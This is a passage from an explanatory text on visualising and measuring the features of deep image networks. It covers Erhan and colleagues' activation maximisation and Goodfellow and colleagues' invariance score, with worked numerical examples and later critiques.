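The simplest way to find out what excites a unit is to run the training images through the network and keep the ones with the highest activation. Erhan and colleagues saw several difficulties with this. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each image matters to the unit, which is hard to tell by looking. They also saw no reason to search only among existing images. If x can be any input of norm ρ, the problem becomes

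x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the final sigmoid. Leaving off the sigmoid does not change which input maximises the unit's activation, but it keeps the search from slowing down where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

Like Berkes and Wiskott, Erhan and colleagues set the norm to the average of the training images. The search then runs as follows.

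1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of h with respect to the pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed.
3. Multiply the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and add it to the picture.
4. Rescale the picture to norm ρ.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

A linear unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) is a good test of the search, because its best input must be proportional to its weights. With ρ = 10 that input is (6, 8), which gives an activation of 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose the search starts at (10, 0), where the activation is 30, and uses a learning rate of 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the first step leads to (13, 4). Rescaling this from length 13.6 to length 10 gives (9.56, 2.94), with an activation of 40.4. The next three rounds bring the activation to 45.6, 48.0 and 49.1 as the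 input turns towards (6, 8). The search fails only if it starts at (−6, −8), where the gradient points straight at the origin and rescaling undoes every step, but a random start will practically never land there.

Erhan and colleagues did not force the pixels to stay between 0 and 1. When they tried this constraint on digits, the pictures were worse, and they argued that the result is meant to work like a filter, which can have negative values, rather than a photograph. They also found that one learning rate worked best for all the units in a layer, so the method needed little computation.

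If the search produces different pictures from different starting points, a researcher can average the pictures, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the method in almost the same words, though its basic formula leaves out the fixed norm. Most later work adds further restrictions, known as image priors, because, as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) notes, earlier versions produced less recognisable images.

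### When the search gives the same answer as the other methods

The gradient of a second-layer unit, Σᵢ vᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) wᵢ, depends on the input only through the first-layer activations sᵢ. If these activations all stay near the middle of their range, each factor sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is close to ¼, and activation maximisation ends at the weighted sum Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, rescaled to norm ρ.

The two answers differ more as the input drives the first layer harder. Suppose two first-layer units with no bias each read one pixel with a weight of 1, and the second-layer unit weights them by 3 and 4. At norm 1, the weighted sum gives (0.6, 0.8) and activation maximisation gives nearly the same answer, about (0.62, 0.78). At norm 10, the weighted sum gives (6, 8), while activation maximisation gives about (6.9, 7.2). Both first-layer units are almost fully on by then, so raising the weaker pixel gains more than raising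 the stronger one further, and the weights of 3 and 4 have little effect on the answer.

Keeping only the strongest filters did little harm in Lee's network, where sparse training had made the other weights small. Erhan and colleagues kept the 100 strongest, a number they picked by eye.

The connection with sampling comes from Bayes' rule:

p(hᵢ = 1 | x) = p(x | hᵢ = 1) p(hᵢ = 1) / p(x)

In a deep belief network, activation maximisation looks for the x that makes the left-hand side largest, but only approximately, because the sigmoid formula only estimates the true probability for higher layers. Clamped sampling draws pictures from p(x | hᵢ = 1), on the right. If this distribution concentrates on a single picture x₊, every sample is x₊, and so is the average. The left-hand side is then zero everywhere except at x₊, so activation maximisation finds x₊ as well.

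Without that concentration, the p(x) in the denominator makes the two methods give different answers. For example, a unit in a digit network might be on for 60% of ordinary sevens, which make up 10% of the pictures the network generates, and for 99% of lone slanted strokes, which make up 0.1%. It is on for 1% of everything else. About 86% of the samples drawn with the unit clamped on will then be sevens and only 1.4% will be lone strokes, because sevens are so much more common. Activation maximisation returns the stroke, because it doesn't weight pictures by how common they are.

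Erhan and colleagues saw this pattern in their results. The samples, and often their averages, looked like training examples, while activation maximisation produced what looked like pieces of images. They suggested that the pieces may describe the unit more accurately, since a sampled picture also reflects all the other units that were on. Their suggestion holds in the made-up example, where the unit detects the stroke, but the sevens show what the unit will usually be responding to in practice.

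*Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) uses a unit's response to define a probability distribution over pictures (a Gibbs distribution), in which pictures that excite the unit more are more probable. Activation maximisation finds the peaks of this distribution. Unlike clamped sampling, sampling from this distribution works for any network, but the distribution contains no information about which pictures are common.

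### The networks and the images

Erhan and colleagues trained deep belief networks and stacks of denoising autoencoders, each with three hidden layers, on two sets of images. The first set contained 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, which a program had made by randomly stretching and bending digits from the standard MNIST collection. The second contained 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from the natural photographs that Olshausen and Field used in 1996. These images were whitened, a process that brings coarse and fine detail to about the same strength.

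The autoencoders learned to remove salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random subset of pixels black or white. Erhan and colleagues preferred this noise to setting pixels to zero because it seemed to suit natural images better.

The digit pictures come from networks that had not yet been trained with labels, because a deep belief network can no longer generate samples once fine-tuning with labels has changed its weights. Labels still had an indirect influence, since Erhan and colleagues chose the layer sizes and learning rates for digits by fine-tuning candidate networks with labels and comparing their classification errors. The natural patches had no classification task, so for those they chose the settings that gave the lowest reconstruction error.

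Erhan and colleagues ran activation maximisation on units in the second and third layers, with nine random starts for each unit, and kept the picture that activated the unit most. They displayed 36 units per layer for the digits and 144 for the natural image patches.

### Nearly the same picture from most starts

For most units, most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same image, and the final activations were also close to each other. Erhan and colleagues called this their main finding and were very surprised by it.

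They had good reason to expect different starts to reach different peaks. A third-layer unit applies weighted sums and sigmoids one after another, and nothing limits its number of peaks in the way the mathematics does for a quadratic unit. Even a very small network can have two peaks. The made-up unit that detects an edge whichever side is bright has one best input with the left side bright and another with the right side bright, and a search will climb to the nearer one. Erhan and colleagues therefore wrote that either the nine starts had been consistently lucky or the units in these networks tend to be more "unimodal", meaning that they have a single peak.

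Nine starts can fairly easily miss a second peak. If one start in ten leads to it, all nine will miss it 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If three in ten lead to it, the chance of missing it drops to 4%. The result is evidence against several peaks that each draw a similar share of starts, but it provides little evidence about peaks that draw only a few.

The random starting pictures were also fairly similar to one another. Every pixel value lay between 0 and 1, so each picture was an even grey plus noise. A short calculation shows that two such pictures are typically about 41 degrees apart on the sphere, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. This matters less for units that ignore overall brightness, as Gabor-like filters largely do, because only the noise affects the direction of their search. It's harder to say how much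 it matters for the digit networks. Starting from noise centred on zero would have been a stricter test.

The finding also fits poorly with a remark in the same paper that some units trained on natural patches seemed to have characteristics of complex cells. A complex cell responds almost equally well to stripes in different positions, so searches from different starting points should arrive at different best inputs. If most units in the deep networks had only one best input, they can't have been as tolerant of shifts as complex cells are.

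Even if a unit's best picture is the same from every starting point, it could reveal little about the unit, for example if it also excites half the layer. To test for this, Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's best picture to the network and recorded how strongly every unit in the layer responded. They arranged the results in a grid, with pictures as rows and units as columns, and rescaled the columns so that units that respond to many patterns would not dominate. The largest values lay along the diagonal, where each unit meets its own picture, so the pictures were mostly specific to their units. However, because of the rescaling, a unit can stand out on the diagonal even if it responds almost as strongly to the other units' pictures.

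### What the pictures showed, layer by layer

In the digit networks, some third-layer pictures looked like digits or distorted versions of them. In a 2010 study of unlabelled training, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described a more definite progression in a deep belief network, from strokes in the first layer to parts of digits in the second and whole digits in the third. Most random starting points again led to nearly the same picture.

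On natural image patches, the second layer of the deep belief network contained gratings, which are stripes that fill the whole patch. Some units in the autoencoders' second and third layers seemed to detect corners, among other things. This fits with Lee and colleagues' finding two years earlier that a deep belief network trained without a sparsity penalty learned very few corner units.

In the deep belief network trained on natural patches, activation maximisation revealed Gabor-like patterns and gratings in the second layer. The first-layer filters lacked the coarse, sparse, Gabor-like look of the autoencoder's filters. Anyone judging the network by its first layer, as was usual at the time, might therefore have dismissed it as a poor model of natural images.

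Restricted Boltzmann machines can learn Gabor filters, and changing the learning rate changes the kind of filter they learn. But in these experiments, the networks that learned Gabor filters never had the lowest reconstruction error. So the network whose filters look best to a researcher may not be the one with the lowest error.

In the 2010 study, Erhan and colleagues took networks that had first trained without labels and visualised the same units before and after fine-tuning with 7.5 million labelled examples. The pictures hardly changed, though the third layer changed more than the first two and the first layer changed least. When they skipped the unlabelled stage and trained a network only on labelled examples, the first-layer filters still picked out small regions of the image, but the pictures for the second and third layers were much harder to interpret.

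This last comparison may mean that unlabelled training gives units simpler functions, or only that it gives them functions that are easy to show in a single image. The network trained on labels alone also recognised digits, so its upper layers were doing something useful, whatever their images looked like.

### Larger patches and later networks

When Erhan and colleagues tried natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, they no longer found a single peak for each unit, so the search did not settle on one picture. The samples from clamped sampling also fell into many different groups, and their average no longer looked like anything. On the smaller patches, the samples for each unit had all shown roughly the same pattern. On digits, they had formed one or two groups per unit, so the average looked like a digit or two digits on top of each other.

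Erhan and colleagues blamed the complexity of the images, and suggested that digits and 12 by 12 patches may be easy enough for these methods to work. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because a digit image has 784 and a 20 by 20 patch has only 400. Digits are all made of a few strokes on an empty background, while a larger piece of a photograph can contain several edges and textures in any combination. Erhan and colleagues did not test the explanation further, but they hoped that convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small region, would again produce clear pictures, even for large images.

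Later evidence mostly goes against the idea that each unit has a single peak. The units in Wang and Ponce's image classifier had several. In one middle layer, searches from random starts got on average 1.53 times as far from a unit's peak, in visual difference, as searches that started at the peak. The gap was wider in later layers, whose peaks were more isolated. Wang and Ponce searched only among images that a generator network can produce, so these were peaks among fairly natural-looking images, not just patterns of noise.

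Similar activations at the end of the search don't establish that there is a single peak either. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes a genetic algorithm that searches without a gradient by breeding new images from the most successful ones. The paper reports that across ten random sets of starting images, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed pixel by pixel. It attributes this to units tolerating some changes, so that many different images can excite them about equally. Erhan and colleagues found agreement in both the activations and the pictures, but only the agreement in the pictures suggests a single peak.

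Part of the reason may be the activation function that each unit applies to its total input. Most networks since about 2012 use rectifiers, which output zero for a negative total and pass a positive total through unchanged, or leaky rectifiers, which shrink negative totals instead of removing them. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) uses very small examples to show how such units can trap a search.

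One of their examples has a single pixel x between −1 (black) and 1 (white). Let L be a leaky rectifier that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, and let the unit compute L(x) + L(−0.2x). A white pixel gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 and a black one gives −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so white is the best input. For negative x, however, the slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which means the unit's output rises as the pixel gets darker. A search that starts at a dark grey therefore ends at black. A unit that sums this function over 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ separate peaks, one for every pattern of black and white, and the random starting point determines which one the search reaches.

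Toy functions show that this can happen, but not that the problem is as bad in trained networks. Linse and colleagues also tested a standard 18-layer image classifier. They left the network unchanged but computed the gradient as if its rectifiers were leaky, which lets the search move past flat regions. After 500 steps, the average activation of the class units reached about 330, compared with about 300 for the ordinary gradient. So the images that the ordinary search produced in 500 steps were not strictly the units' optimal stimuli.

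The 2009 finding is best understood as applying to small networks of sigmoid units trained on simple images. The same group reproduced it on digits, but it does not hold for large photographs or image classifiers.

### No measure for choosing between the pictures

Erhan and colleagues compared the three kinds of picture for units in the second layer of their deep belief networks. Many of the pictures for a given unit had features in common, which is some reassurance that these features were not artefacts of a single method. The pictures also differed in consistent ways. On digits, the average of the clamped samples nearly always had the shape of a digit. The weighted sum seemed to find only parts of what activation maximisation found, and activation maximisation gave the sharpest patterns. Erhan and colleagues thought the results of activation maximisation were the most interesting, but acknowledged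 that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

The unit's own activation cannot be used to compare the methods fairly. Activation maximisation searches for the highest activation, so it would score best by design, even if the resulting picture were unlike any input the network receives in practice. Judging pictures by their resemblance to real images would favour sampling in the same way. Sharpness is also unsuitable, because a sharp picture can misrepresent what the unit responds to.

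A fairer test would show people the pictures and ask them to predict which new images will strongly activate the unit. Erhan and colleagues did not run such a test, so their comparison can't show whether the weighted sum omits something needed to activate the unit, or whether activation maximisation adds something unnecessary. It also can't show whether a person who finds a picture interesting understands the unit any better.

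Erhan and colleagues conceded in their 2010 paper that one image per unit "does not do justice" to a nonlinear feature, because it leaves out the other patterns that strongly activate the unit. For example, two units can respond most strongly to the same stroke, but one may respond only to that exact stroke while the other still responds when the stroke is shifted, thickened or rotated.

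## A firing-rate score for invariance (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2009)

If two units respond most strongly to the same stroke, a researcher can tell them apart by changing the stroke slightly and counting how often each unit still responds. Goodfellow and colleagues built a score on this idea in 2009, the year Erhan and colleagues published their pictures of higher-layer units. Like Berkes and Wiskott's definition of invariance, the score only covers changes around a unit's best inputs. But it needs no formula for the unit. The researcher only has to run inputs through the network and record the activations, so the score works at any depth.

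Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to stacked autoencoders and to a two-layer convolutional deep belief network, a kind of network that Lee and colleagues had introduced that year. All the networks learned from still photographs of outdoor scenes without artificial objects. The test videos came from different places.

### When a unit counts as firing

An activation can take any value in a range, so the test needs a rule for when a unit has responded. Unit i fires on an input x if

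sᵢhᵢ(x) > tᵢ

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation, tᵢ is a threshold, and the sign sᵢ is either 1 or −1.

The sign matters because a tanh unit can signal a feature with low values as easily as with high ones. For example, a unit might output −0.9 for vertical edges and about 0.3 for everything else. It would seem to respond to every picture without a vertical edge if s = 1, but to vertical edges if s = −1. Goodfellow and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the unit the higher invariance score, except in networks with a sparsity penalty, where they fixed the sign at 1 because high values are rare.

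They also gave each unit its own threshold, choosing it so that the unit fired on 1% of random inputs. This percentage is the unit's global firing rate,

G(i) = E[fᵢ(x)]

where fᵢ(x) is 1 if the unit fires on x and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over random inputs. With equal firing rates, no unit can gain by firing often. The rule also makes the scale of the activations irrelevant. If an increasing curve stretches or squashes a unit's output, the threshold moves along with it, and the unit still fires on the same inputs.

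Some units cannot fire on exactly 1% of inputs. A saturated tanh unit may output the same number, to the last digit the computer stores, on 5% of all patches. A threshold just below that number lets in all of them, and a threshold at that number lets in none. In such cases Goodfellow and colleagues accepted a rate above 1%. (They wrote that they took the smallest threshold with a rate above 1%, but lower thresholds make a unit fire more often, so they presumably meant the largest.)

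### From firing rates to a score

The next step is to collect a set Z of inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible. These come from the test's own pictures, not from activation maximisation. Strong activation matters because rotating a picture is only informative about a unit if the picture contains the unit's preferred feature.

Each input z in this set then gets a local trajectory, a list of changed versions of it:

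T(z) = {τ(z, γ) : γ ∈ Γ}

The function τ transforms the picture, and γ is the amount, such as the number of degrees of rotation. The amounts in Γ must be small, such as all rotations of less than 15 degrees, because the transformed picture should still show the same thing. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a good unit for sixes should stop firing.

The local firing rate is the share of these changed inputs on which the unit fires:

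L(i) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z∈Z} (1/|T(z)|) Σ_{x∈T(z)} fᵢ(x)

The invariance score divides the local rate by the global one:

S(i) = L(i) / G(i)

Suppose Z holds ten video patches, and each trajectory is a patch plus the five frames before it and the five after it. That makes 110 frames in total. If the unit fires on 44 of them, L is 0.4. If G is 0.01, the unit's score is 40.

A unit that fires on all 110 frames scores 100, the maximum possible when the global firing rate is 1%. The saturated unit that fires on 5% of all patches can't score above 20. A unit that outputs the same number for every input fires either always or never. If it always fires, its local and global firing rates are both 1, so its score is 1.

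In this example, a unit with no invariance can score well above 1 because each trajectory includes the best patch. A unit that fires on the ten best patches and on none of their neighbours has a local rate of 10/110 and scores about 9.

### From units to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues scored a whole network by ranking the units in its deepest layer by S and averaging the scores of the top fraction p. They called the result Inv_p(N).

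Goodfellow and colleagues left out the lower-scoring units because a good network may use different units to represent an object's position, orientation and identity. The orientation units have to change their activation when the object turns to be useful, so an average over all units would penalise the network for having them.

The choice of p can determine which of two networks scores higher. Suppose a fifth of the units in network A score 60 and the rest score 5, while every unit in network B scores 25. With p = 0.2, A scores 60 and B scores 25, but with p = 1, A's score falls to 16 and B's stays at 25. Goodfellow and colleagues used p = 1 in their experiments on sparsity and p = 0.2 in those on depth, so the scores from these experiments are not on the same scale.

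In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Facundo Quiroga and colleagues (2023) objected that Goodfellow and colleagues offered no method for choosing p and no evidence that units specialise in this way. They added that different transformations may need different values of p. The objection about choosing p seems right, since nothing in the formula favours 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.5.

### The grating test

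Like Berkes and Wiskott, Goodfellow and colleagues tested their units with gratings, which they generated with the formula

I(x, y) = b + a sin(ω(x cos θ + y sin θ − φ))

Here ω sets how narrow the stripes are, θ is their orientation, φ shifts them sideways, a is the contrast, and b is the average brightness. The random inputs combined each of four stripe widths with every orientation and shift from 0 to π in steps of π/20. That makes 4 × 21 × 21 = 1,764 gratings, so a unit with a global rate of 1% fires on about 18 of them.

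For each unit, they found a grating that excited it strongly and then varied one number while holding the others fixed. The translation test moved φ by up to π in either direction in steps of π/20, and the rotation test moved θ over the same range in steps of π/40. (The paper's main text gives ω for the rotation test, but changing ω would alter the stripe width, so the θ given in a footnote must be correct.) These changes are large enough that a unit scores 100 for rotation only if it keeps firing while the stripes turn through every orientation.

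A fairly high score for translation is easier to get. For example, a linear unit may respond to only one orientation and stripe width. As the stripes move, its response varies like a cosine, so it is positive for half of all positions. Hardly any other grating excites the unit, so the threshold must be close to zero for it to fire on 18 gratings. The unit then fires on about half of the trajectory and scores about 50, although it is as sensitive to position as a simple cell.

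### The video test

A grating can vary only in position, orientation and stripe width, and it is hard to write a function τ that rotates a photographed object in depth. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore filmed scenes in which the picture shifted, rotated in its own plane (2-D rotation) or showed an object from a changing angle (3-D rotation).

In this test, τ(x, γ) is the patch at the same place in the picture γ frames later, and γ runs from −5 to 5. The random inputs are patches from anywhere in the test videos. A researcher can measure tolerance to 3-D rotation by using videos that contain it, without having to program the rotation.

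The camera recorded 60 frames a second, so the eleven frames of a trajectory span a sixth of a second. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted small steps because lower layers are probably invariant only to small changes. NORB, an existing collection of photographed objects, changes the viewpoint in jumps that would have been too large for those layers.

Each video had at least a hundred frames. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the frames to 320 by 180 pixels, whitened them with a filter and adjusted the contrast smoothly over time. They cropped the picture tightly if the intended movement was visible only near the centre, as when the camera circled an object.

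### How well the two tests agreed

To check the videos against the gratings, Goodfellow and colleagues scored 378 one-layer autoencoders on both. For translation, networks that did well with the gratings also did well with the videos.

For rotation, scores on the videos followed scores on the grating orientation test much less closely. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to rotating the camera by hand, which adds small movements of other kinds. The tests also differ in range. The gratings turn all the way round, while a handheld camera turns only slightly in a sixth of a second, and a unit could easily tolerate a small turn but not a large one.

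Another possible explanation was that the rotation videos measured translation, because a patch far from the centre of a rotating picture mostly moves sideways. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted each network's rotation score against its translation score and found no clear trend. This counts against the explanation but doesn't establish that the videos measure rotation, since a test full of random error would also show no trend. The evidence that the video test works is therefore good for translation and weak for 2-D rotation, and the gratings cannot check 3-D rotation.

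### Sparsity and weight decay

The 378 autoencoders differed in two settings, the target of the sparsity penalty and the weight decay, which penalises large weights. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the scores of all the units in each network.

Both settings had a large effect on the score. An autoencoder with neither penalty scored 25.88, and the best one scored 32.41, about 25% more. When the scores were plotted against the two settings, the high scores formed a curved ridge along which more of one penalty went with less of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues interpreted the ridge as the region where the network is constrained enough to discard some information about the picture but can still pick out meaningful patterns.

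The best networks had learned edge detectors that looked like Gabor filters. Researchers already regarded such filters as good first-layer features, so this is some evidence that the score measures the right thing. But the network without penalties still reached 80% of the best score, even though it had learned weights with very fine, rapidly changing patterns. The score alone did not show how different the two sets of filters looked.

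Networks in which every unit had learned essentially the same function mostly scored very low, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. It scores each unit separately, so a network with a thousand copies of one excellent detector would score as highly as that detector alone.

### Depth in stacked autoencoders

Many researchers expected lower layers to learn to tolerate small shifts and rotations, and higher layers to combine these into greater tolerance. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with autoencoders of one, two and three layers. They used only weight decay, without a sparsity penalty, partly because most successful image classifiers at the time had no such penalty and partly because tuning only one setting per layer allowed a finer search.

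They trained 73 networks, choosing the weight decay in each layer from seven values between 0 and 10. For each depth, they picked the network with the best average score over the transformations. They then trained 100 more copies of each of these networks, changing only the random starting weights.

Average invariance rose with depth (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), so chance differences between starting weights can't explain the increase. But the increase was small. Across all three depths, the plotted scores stayed between 31 and 35.5 for translation, between 15 and 19.5 for 2-D rotation, and between 6.5 and 11 for 3-D rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that choosing the right sparsity and weight decay increased invariance more than adding layers did.

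With 100 copies per depth, even a small effect can produce a tiny p-value. If copies of the same network typically differ by 0.2 points, a one-point gain gives a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. The p-value also accounts only for variation in the starting weights. It doesn't show whether other videos would have given the same result, or whether the search favoured the deeper networks. A one-layer network has seven possible settings, a two-layer network 49 and a three-layer network 343. More settings give more chances to find a high scorer, and Goodfellow and colleagues selected the winners by the same score they reported.

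The results for each transformation are more interesting than the average. Deeper networks became slightly less tolerant of translation, but their tolerance of both kinds of rotation rose by a larger amount. This fits the idea that higher layers handle more complicated changes. A larger field of view can't explain the gain, because all the layers received the same 14 by 14 pixel patch, directly or through the layers below.

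Goodfellow and colleagues described this result differently in two abstracts. In the paper's abstract, they wrote that stacked autoencoders become "modestly" more invariant with depth, and that stacking alone may not be enough. In the abstract on the conference website, they wrote that deep autoencoders "become invariant to increasingly complex image transformations with depth", without mentioning the size of the effect. The gain in rotation scores supports the direction of this claim, but "become invariant" is too strong for a change of a few points on a scale that goes up to 100. They also wrote in the website abstract that the new tests agree with existing measures of invariance, which was true of translation but not of rotation.

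Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) adopted the stronger reading in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, citing the experiments for the observation that deeper features are "generally more invariant" to changes such as geometric transformations. That describes the convolutional network well, but Rifai and colleagues were building autoencoders, for which Goodfellow and colleagues had found a much weaker effect.

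Rifai and colleagues found a different kind of evidence that depth helps in autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with a penalty on how much the activations change in response to tiny changes in the input. When they stacked a second layer on the first, the activations changed even less as the input moved away from a training example in a random direction. However, a random direction in pixel space looks like noise, so this doesn't show that the second layer tolerates rotation.

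### The convolutional deep belief network

In the convolutional network, depth made a much larger difference:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grating phase (translation) | 68.7 | 95.3 | 38.2% |
| Grating orientation (2-D rotation) | 52.3 | 77.8 | 48.7% |
| Natural video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 | 51.0% |
| Natural video, 3-D rotation | 10.7 | 19.3 | 79.5% |

The percentages are the published ones, and they differ slightly from what the rounded scores give (38.7% for grating phase, for example).

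Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the percentage gains were larger on the videos, and largest for 3-D rotation, the most complex change. They saw this as a sign that depth helps most where the task is hardest. But the percentages exaggerate the pattern, because a first-layer score of 68.7 can rise by at most 46% before reaching the maximum of 100, while a score of 10.7 can rise by a far larger percentage. In points, the order is reversed, with the two grating scores rising by about 26 each and the two video scores by about 8.

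At a global firing rate of 1%, the first layer's video score of 10.7 means that a unit fired on 10.7% of the frames, or about 1.2 of the eleven in each trajectory. One of those is the best frame, so the first layer had almost no tolerance to 3-D rotation. In the second layer, a unit fired on about 2.1 frames. The extra frame is a real improvement, but it covers only a sixtieth of a second of movement.

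Some of the improvement comes from the network's design, because pooling makes responses less sensitive to small shifts whatever the detectors have learned. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and treated the result partly as a check on the score, which should be high for a network designed to be invariant. The score passes this check for translation. The network was not designed for invariance to 3-D rotation, so the rise there is less expected, although pooling could explain part of it because turning an object by a tiny angle also shifts it slightly in the picture.

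Results from later networks confirm that the score depends strongly on pooling. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) describes a network that applies its detectors to a picture at several sizes and keeps the strongest response. On test pictures resized to between 0.3 and 1.2 times their original size, the network's units scored higher than those of an ordinary convolutional network.

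*Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) reports invariance scores for image classifiers trained on labelled images. The images were tested with flips, rotations of 15 degrees and small shifts, and a detector counted as firing only if it fired at the same position for the original and the changed image. In the networks for small images, scores jumped after the pooling layers. They tended to rise with depth, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found, but some layers scored lower than the layer before. In a larger network, scores peaked at the first, fourth and seventh layers, which is hard to reconcile with invariance building up steadily.

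An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, as random units were for Berkes and Wiskott. Goodfellow and colleagues reported no scores for networks with random weights, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the convolutional network's invariance came from training and how much from its design.

### Units for object categories

A unit that tolerates every change in how a car looks would in effect signal "car". Goodfellow and colleagues saw extending the measure to such units as a natural next step and tried it on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories. They scored each unit by the mutual information between its response and the category, which measures how much the response reduces uncertainty about the category. The score is zero if the unit responds equally to all categories. If the categories were the same size, a unit that fired for every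 picture in one category and no others would score about 0.08 bits.

None of the networks gave good results. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that learning algorithms were not yet good enough to find such units from natural images alone.

That may be right, but their set-up made success unlikely for any algorithm. The training photographs contained no artificial objects, so a network could not have learned about chairs or aeroplanes from them. The autoencoders also took in only 14 by 14 pixels at a time, too small an area for most objects. Lee and colleagues had found units for faces, motorbikes and cars in networks whose upper layers had learned from photographs of those categories.

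### What else can change a score

The speed of the camera affects every video score. Suppose a unit keeps firing when its edge shifts by up to two pixels either way. If the picture moves by one pixel per frame, the unit fires on five of the eleven frames and scores 45. If the picture moves by three pixels per frame, the same unit fires only on the best frame and scores 9. It is therefore fair to compare networks on the same videos, but not to compare translation scores with rotation scores. The autoencoders' higher scores for translation may only mean that the camera panned slowly and circled objects quickly. Video speed also affects the size of both changes in the finding that deeper autoencoders became slightly less invariant to translation and more invariant to rotation.

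Receptive-field size can also affect the score. A first-layer pooling unit in the convolutional network covers 11 by 11 pixels, and a second-layer one covers 31 by 31. An edge that starts in the centre and moves two pixels per frame leaves the smaller window after three frames but is still inside the larger one after five. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as a reason not to compare the convolutional network's scores with the autoencoders'. Comparing the convolutional network's two layers also calls for caution, because part of the second layer's advantage may come from its larger window.

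A high score can also come from parts of the input that stay the same. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) describes a similar ratio for sports videos. The ratio is the average similarity between frames up to five apart divided by the average similarity between all frames, as measured by the image classifier VGG-16. It rose from 2.30 in an early layer to 4.00 near the top, which looks like growing tolerance to movement. The researchers then traced which pixels accounted for the similarity. In a clip of a corner kick, part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which stood still. In a clip of a golfer, part came from a small red object in the grass.

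Goodfellow and colleagues moved the camera, so their videos probably had less of this problem. But a long straight edge that slides along its own length looks the same in every frame, so a unit that detects it will fire on all eleven frames even if it can't tolerate any change.

Because the test uses neighbouring frames, it is also less informative about networks trained on video. Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned that they were looking into slow features, the approach Berkes and Wiskott had used. A unit trained to change as little as possible between successive frames would score well almost by definition, so a high score would be weaker evidence that it had learned something useful.

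Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, pointed out that a firing rate of 1% can penalise a good unit. Suppose a tenth of all pictures show dogs, and a unit responds more strongly to every dog than to anything else. The unit separates dogs from other things perfectly, but at a rate of 1% it fires only on the tenth of the dog pictures that activate it most. When one of those dogs turns its head, the activation may drop to the level of an average dog, and the unit stops firing even though it still distinguishes the dog from everything else. Purushwalkam and Gupta instead set the threshold so that a unit fires as often as the category occurs, which is 10% here. This requires labelled pictures, which the 2009 score did not need.

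*Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) raises the related problem that the score covers only the pictures in a unit's top 1%, while a unit can also contribute to a network's decisions at lower activations. A unit might be very stable around the inputs that activate it most but unstable in the range where it usually operates.

The strongest evidence against the score comes from Quiroga and colleagues, who tested whether it rises when invariance does. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, some with only the original pictures and others with copies rotated, resized or shifted by increasing amounts. Networks trained on the altered copies classify altered pictures much better, so at least some of their units should be more invariant, but in many cases their score was lower.

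But Quiroga and colleagues computed a modified version of the score. To save memory, they estimated each threshold from a normal distribution instead of finding the top 1% of the recorded activations. As printed, their formula places the threshold at the bottom 1% of the distribution, so a unit would fire on 99% of inputs. Their formula for the local firing rate also averages over all the pictures in a set, not just the ones that excite the unit most. The ratio therefore mainly compares how often a unit fires on changed and unchanged pictures, and it can be close to 1 even for a unit with no invariance.

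Another of their findings suggests that the approximation mattered. They reported different scores for the same units before and after the ELU activation function. ELU is increasing, so a threshold at the exact top 1% would select the same inputs before and after it, and the scores would be identical. Their experiment is therefore a good reason to repeat the test with the original definition, but it doesn't show that the original score fails.

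## From one best image to the range of inputs a unit accepts (2010 to 2018)

The invariance score covers only the changes a researcher thinks of in advance, and a single best image shows no changes. Between 2010 and 2018, several groups looked for ways to show the whole range of inputs a unit accepts.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues used simple and complex cells to explain the problem in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered complex cells in the 1960s, proposed that a complex cell adds up the outputs of several simple cells that prefer the same orientation but different positions. This sum is rarely perfectly even. In Cadena and colleagues' simulation, the response stays above 80% of its maximum wherever the stripes are, but it is slightly higher at one position than at all the others. Without any pressure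 to produce different images, four out of six searches ended at that position. Activation maximisation therefore gives a single Gabor patch for this cell, as it does for a simple cell that responds only to stripes in one place.

A single best picture is therefore weak evidence against invariance. For most of the units that Erhan and colleagues studied in 2009, every starting point led to nearly the same picture, but those units may still have responded almost as strongly to stripes in other positions.

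### Second derivatives at the best input

In an ordinary convolutional network, a pooling unit combines copies of one detector at neighbouring positions, so its design gives it tolerance to shifts and nothing else. In 2010, Le, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, relaxed this rule. In their networks, only detectors k steps apart have to share weights. Neighbouring detectors can differ, and a pooling unit can combine, say, an upright edge with a slightly tilted one. Its output is

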